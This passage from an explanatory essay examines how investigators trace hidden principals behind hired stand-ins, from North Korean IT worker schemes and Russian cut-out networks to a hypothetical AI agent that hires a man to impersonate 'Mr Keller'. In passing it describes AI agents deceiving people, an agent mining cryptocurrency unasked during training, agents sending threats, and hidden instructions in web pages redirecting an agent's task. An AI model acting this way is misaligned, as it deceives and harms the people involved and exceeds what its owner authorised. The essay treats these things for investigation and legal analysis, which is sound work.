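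In April 2026, Wang was sentenced to 108 months and another helper, Zhenxing Wang, to 92 months. Prosecutors had also charged eight people from China and Taiwan by name, but all of them were still at large. Investigators can therefore identify a principal without being able to arrest him.

These cases cover only a small part of the business. The US Treasury estimates that North Korean IT workers generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

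That alert, issued on July 31, 2026, warns that the workers increasingly use third parties to win an employer's trust and "even establish in-person contact." The governments behind it include those of Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint statement on North Korean IT Workers*. These governments still recommend in-person interviews.

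The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) also lists signs that a group of accounts may be connected. Several accounts may share an identity document or an internet address, or someone may collect wages through an account in another person's name. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as two colleagues using the same office network, so it is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove guilt.

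Investigators who find an AI's stand-in could also wrongly assume that this person is in charge. The FBI reports that some North Koreans get a job and then hire freelancers, usually in South Asia or West Africa, to do the work for a fraction of the salary. An employer who traces the work to a programmer in Lagos might make the same mistake and think the programmer was behind the deception, when he may not know who hired him.

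### How Russian networks use layers

Russia's low-level agents in Europe are evidence of how a principal can hide behind several people. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) analysed 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and similar activities. More than a third took part in several operations, and over a quarter were active in more than one country.

Schuurman analyzed who was connected to whom and found strict hierarchies in which people knew little about other parts of the network. Intelligence officers appeared to work through *cut-outs*, intermediaries placed between a handler and a recruit so that neither can identify the other. An arrested arsonist might know only a name on Telegram.

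But the officers did not always follow their own precautions, and some of their mistakes exposed direct links between recruits and the Russian services. An earlier version of the study, *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), attributes the lapses to officers of the GRU and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

The number of reused agents may partly reflect who gets caught. If each operation carries a 5% risk of discovery, someone who carries out five has a 23% chance of being caught. If only one agent in ten did five operations and the rest did one, reused agents would make up about a third of those caught. On the other hand, investigators may miss a suspect's earlier operations and wrongly count him as a beginner.

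Commentators disagree about whether "disposable" is the right word for these recruits. Hans Jakob Schindler of the Counter Extremism Project told Euronews (2025) that recruiters hire them for a single purpose, so they understand little of the structure behind them. *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Moscow Times, counters that Russian services hope such agents will progress to more damaging work. Both can be right, since a recruit can carry out several tasks without learning who ordered them. Investigators may therefore learn more from his phone than from questioning him.

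*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (February 2026), an update from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators since February 2022. About 95% of the perpetrators were not formally affiliated with Russian intelligence, but roughly 90% acted with at least one other person. An investigator who catches one therefore has a good chance of finding another, even if neither knows the principal.

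According to ICCT, surveillance footage showed a Russian man putting up posters on the Arc de Triomphe in Paris, and he then reported to the head of an association suspected of spreading Kremlin propaganda. French authorities arrested three people in November 2025. ICCT also links an attempted arson in Lithuania to a wider group of Colombians involved in sabotage in Poland, the Czech Republic and Romania. Local police might have seen each attack as isolated.

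European authorities divide related cases by type of crime. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia’s ‘Disposable Agents’* points out that one office may investigate a warehouse fire as arson while another treats the surveillance of a military site as espionage. Records that connect the two cases are useful only if someone compares them.

That can take years. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its update, 29 predated the newly monitored period. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified the perpetrators. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often a stand-in gets caught.

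### What investigators find if the patron is an AI

Suppose the police find the man who met Dana. He says a client hired him through a website to play Mr Keller, and shows them the messages. The website gives the police the client's account, which somebody paid for with cryptocurrency. If the website's records are like RentAHuman's, they also show whether the task came through a software connection. The email address on the account leads to an AI agent running on a rented server.

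The next step depends on who runs the agent's model. If a company runs it, that company may have a customer's name, payment card details, internet addresses and records of what the agent wrote. Such records can expose a user. Krook cites Anthropic's discovery in 2025 that hackers were using its model Claude against about 30 organisations.

If the AI runs on an openly available model, no AI company needs to have an account for it. There is still a computing bill, and the server's owner may know who pays it. If the AI uses somebody else's computers without permission, the victim may notice an unexpected bill or a slow machine. Any of these clues could lead investigators to the AI's owner, if it has one.

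Logs are the best evidence of who decided what. If the owner wrote "hire a man to pose as Keller", the deception was his idea. If he wrote "find good research and fund it", and the agent later invented Keller by itself, he may be as surprised as Dana. Krook mentions an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training, although the researchers had not asked it to. Investigators should also check whether the agent read a web page or email containing hidden instructions, because an outsider could have used them to change its task.

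Courts already use conversations with AI as evidence. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. When sentencing him, the judge considered his messages to a chatbot, which had told him he could do it.

But the logs must still exist when investigators ask for them. Krook points to a lawsuit by The New York Times in which a US court ordered that chatbot conversations be preserved. That was a civil copyright case, so it is only indirect evidence of what the police could obtain, but it shows that a court can stop a company from deleting such records.

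Without logs, it can be impossible to tell an AI from a careful human. A rented server, an email account and some cryptocurrency look much the same whether an AI or a person was using them. The police might find no human owner because none exists or because the owner hid well, so they should not conclude that an AI acted alone just because they haven't found a person.

Krook quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares abandoned agents to space junk, satellites that people have "lobbed into orbit and then forgotten". The comparison is useful but incomplete, because an agent needs a working computer. Investigators who find that computer can ask its operator to switch the agent off, even if they can't find anybody to arrest. The scheme may continue if another copy is running elsewhere.

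### Who is liable

Krook asks who would be guilty under English law if an AI organised a crime through hired people. In the case of the poisoned apple, the court could convict Saunders in place of his innocent wife, but it could not have convicted an AI in his position, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent.

A stand-in's liability depends mainly on what he knew. To be guilty of helping with a crime, he must know the "essential matters" that make it one. He doesn't have to know who his client is, and a court can convict him even if it could never convict the client. A stand-in who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may also be guilty, since English law can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge.

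The AI's owner is clearly liable if he told it to commit the crime. If he gave it a lawful task and it chose a criminal method, he probably lacks the necessary intent. Krook argues that an owner who wanted one crime may also be liable for a more serious crime of the same kind if he foresaw that it might happen. That argument relies on a rule the UK Supreme Court rejected in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so such an owner would be harder to convict than Krook suggests.

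Krook sets out five scenarios, each with an owner, an AI, a developer and a hired human. Of the 20 resulting combinations, the party is clearly liable in one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party escapes liability in nine. Five of those nine are the AI itself, which no court could punish anyway, so the count overstates the gap. The hired human could be liable in all five scenarios if he knew enough. The worrying case is one in which he knew nothing and the police can't identify an owner.

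Several reforms could narrow the gap, but Krook sees problems with each:

- *Make the AI itself liable.* Punishing one copy would not affect the others, and punishing the whole model would affect copies that did nothing wrong. Krook rejects this option.
- *Make the owner strictly liable*, so that he is responsible without having intended harm, much as English law treats the keeper of a dangerous animal. It would be hard to apply this to an owner whose agent had never misbehaved before.
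- *Require a human to approve the agent's decisions.* An agent may make hundreds of decisions, most of them trivial, and people tend to approve what a machine recommends without much thought.
- *Make developers strictly liable for serious public harm.* This would give them a reason to be more careful, but they have not managed to stop users from getting round their safeguards despite years of research.
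- *Give each agent an identifier tied to a human.* Investigators would then have a name to start from, but an agent could return under a new identifier.

Krook also wants hired workers to be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and suggests that courts may come to expect them to check suspicious orders from an AI. It seems fair to expect someone to ask questions before accepting a huge transfer of money for a stranger. But strict liability could punish people like Lo-Letha Hall, the Uber driver sent to collect a package for scammers, who had little reason to suspect anything.

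Punishing an innocent stand-in for attending could also make investigations harder, because he would have less reason to tell the police that he had been there. Krook notes that the police may already be tempted to pursue the hired human because he is the only person they can identify. If they convicted him, they could lose their best witness.

### What a stand-in can tell the police

Investigators should first ask the stand-in how he got the job. If it came through a website, they need the original messages, not his summary, because the wording, times and account names may provide further leads. They should also ask whether he has met anyone on the client's side. If a woman handed him an envelope of cash outside a railway station, the police can look for her in camera footage. She may also have been hired, in which case they can ask her who hired her.

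Investigators can look for anything that connects the stand-in to other people. The client may have asked him to recommend a friend, sent him someone else's instructions by mistake, or paid him from an account that also paid others. Even a stand-in who doesn't know who hired him could help investigators find the rest of the operation.

Messages from an AI may contain evidence that a human handler would have left out. Krook imagines an agent that tells a worker, in effect, that its owner asked for one thing but it has decided to ask for another. If the worker saved that message, it could suggest that an owner exists and that he didn't order the crime, even after the logs were gone. The police should still look for other evidence, because an AI can be wrong about its owner or lie.

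A stand-in can also keep in contact with the client while the police watch. The FBI caught Jonathan Toebbe after writing to him for months while posing as his buyer. Here the stand-in might report that the meeting went well and ask for the rest of his money. A new payment would give the police a more useful trail than a year-old one whose money has already passed through several accounts. The stand-in could also ask to meet the client. If the client sends someone, the police have another person to question.

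The client may notice a change in the stand-in's behaviour and stop replying, and the police could then lose both the contact and the logs. The police should therefore ask companies to preserve their records before the stand-in sends anything that might warn the client.

A guilty stand-in may cooperate to get a shorter sentence, which US federal judges can give to defendants who help prosecutors pursue others. Fear can also stop a stand-in from cooperating. The FBI reports that North Korean IT workers have threatened helpers with violence to make them continue, and an AI could also send threats, or hire someone to make them look real. The police may have to protect a stand-in before he will talk.

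A committed ally of an AI would be the hardest stand-in to question. He might refuse to name the AI or believe that he is protecting something valuable. But he would probably know far more than a man hired for one afternoon, and if he had opened the AI's bank account and signed its lease, both would be in his name. The police could search his home and question his landlord without his help.
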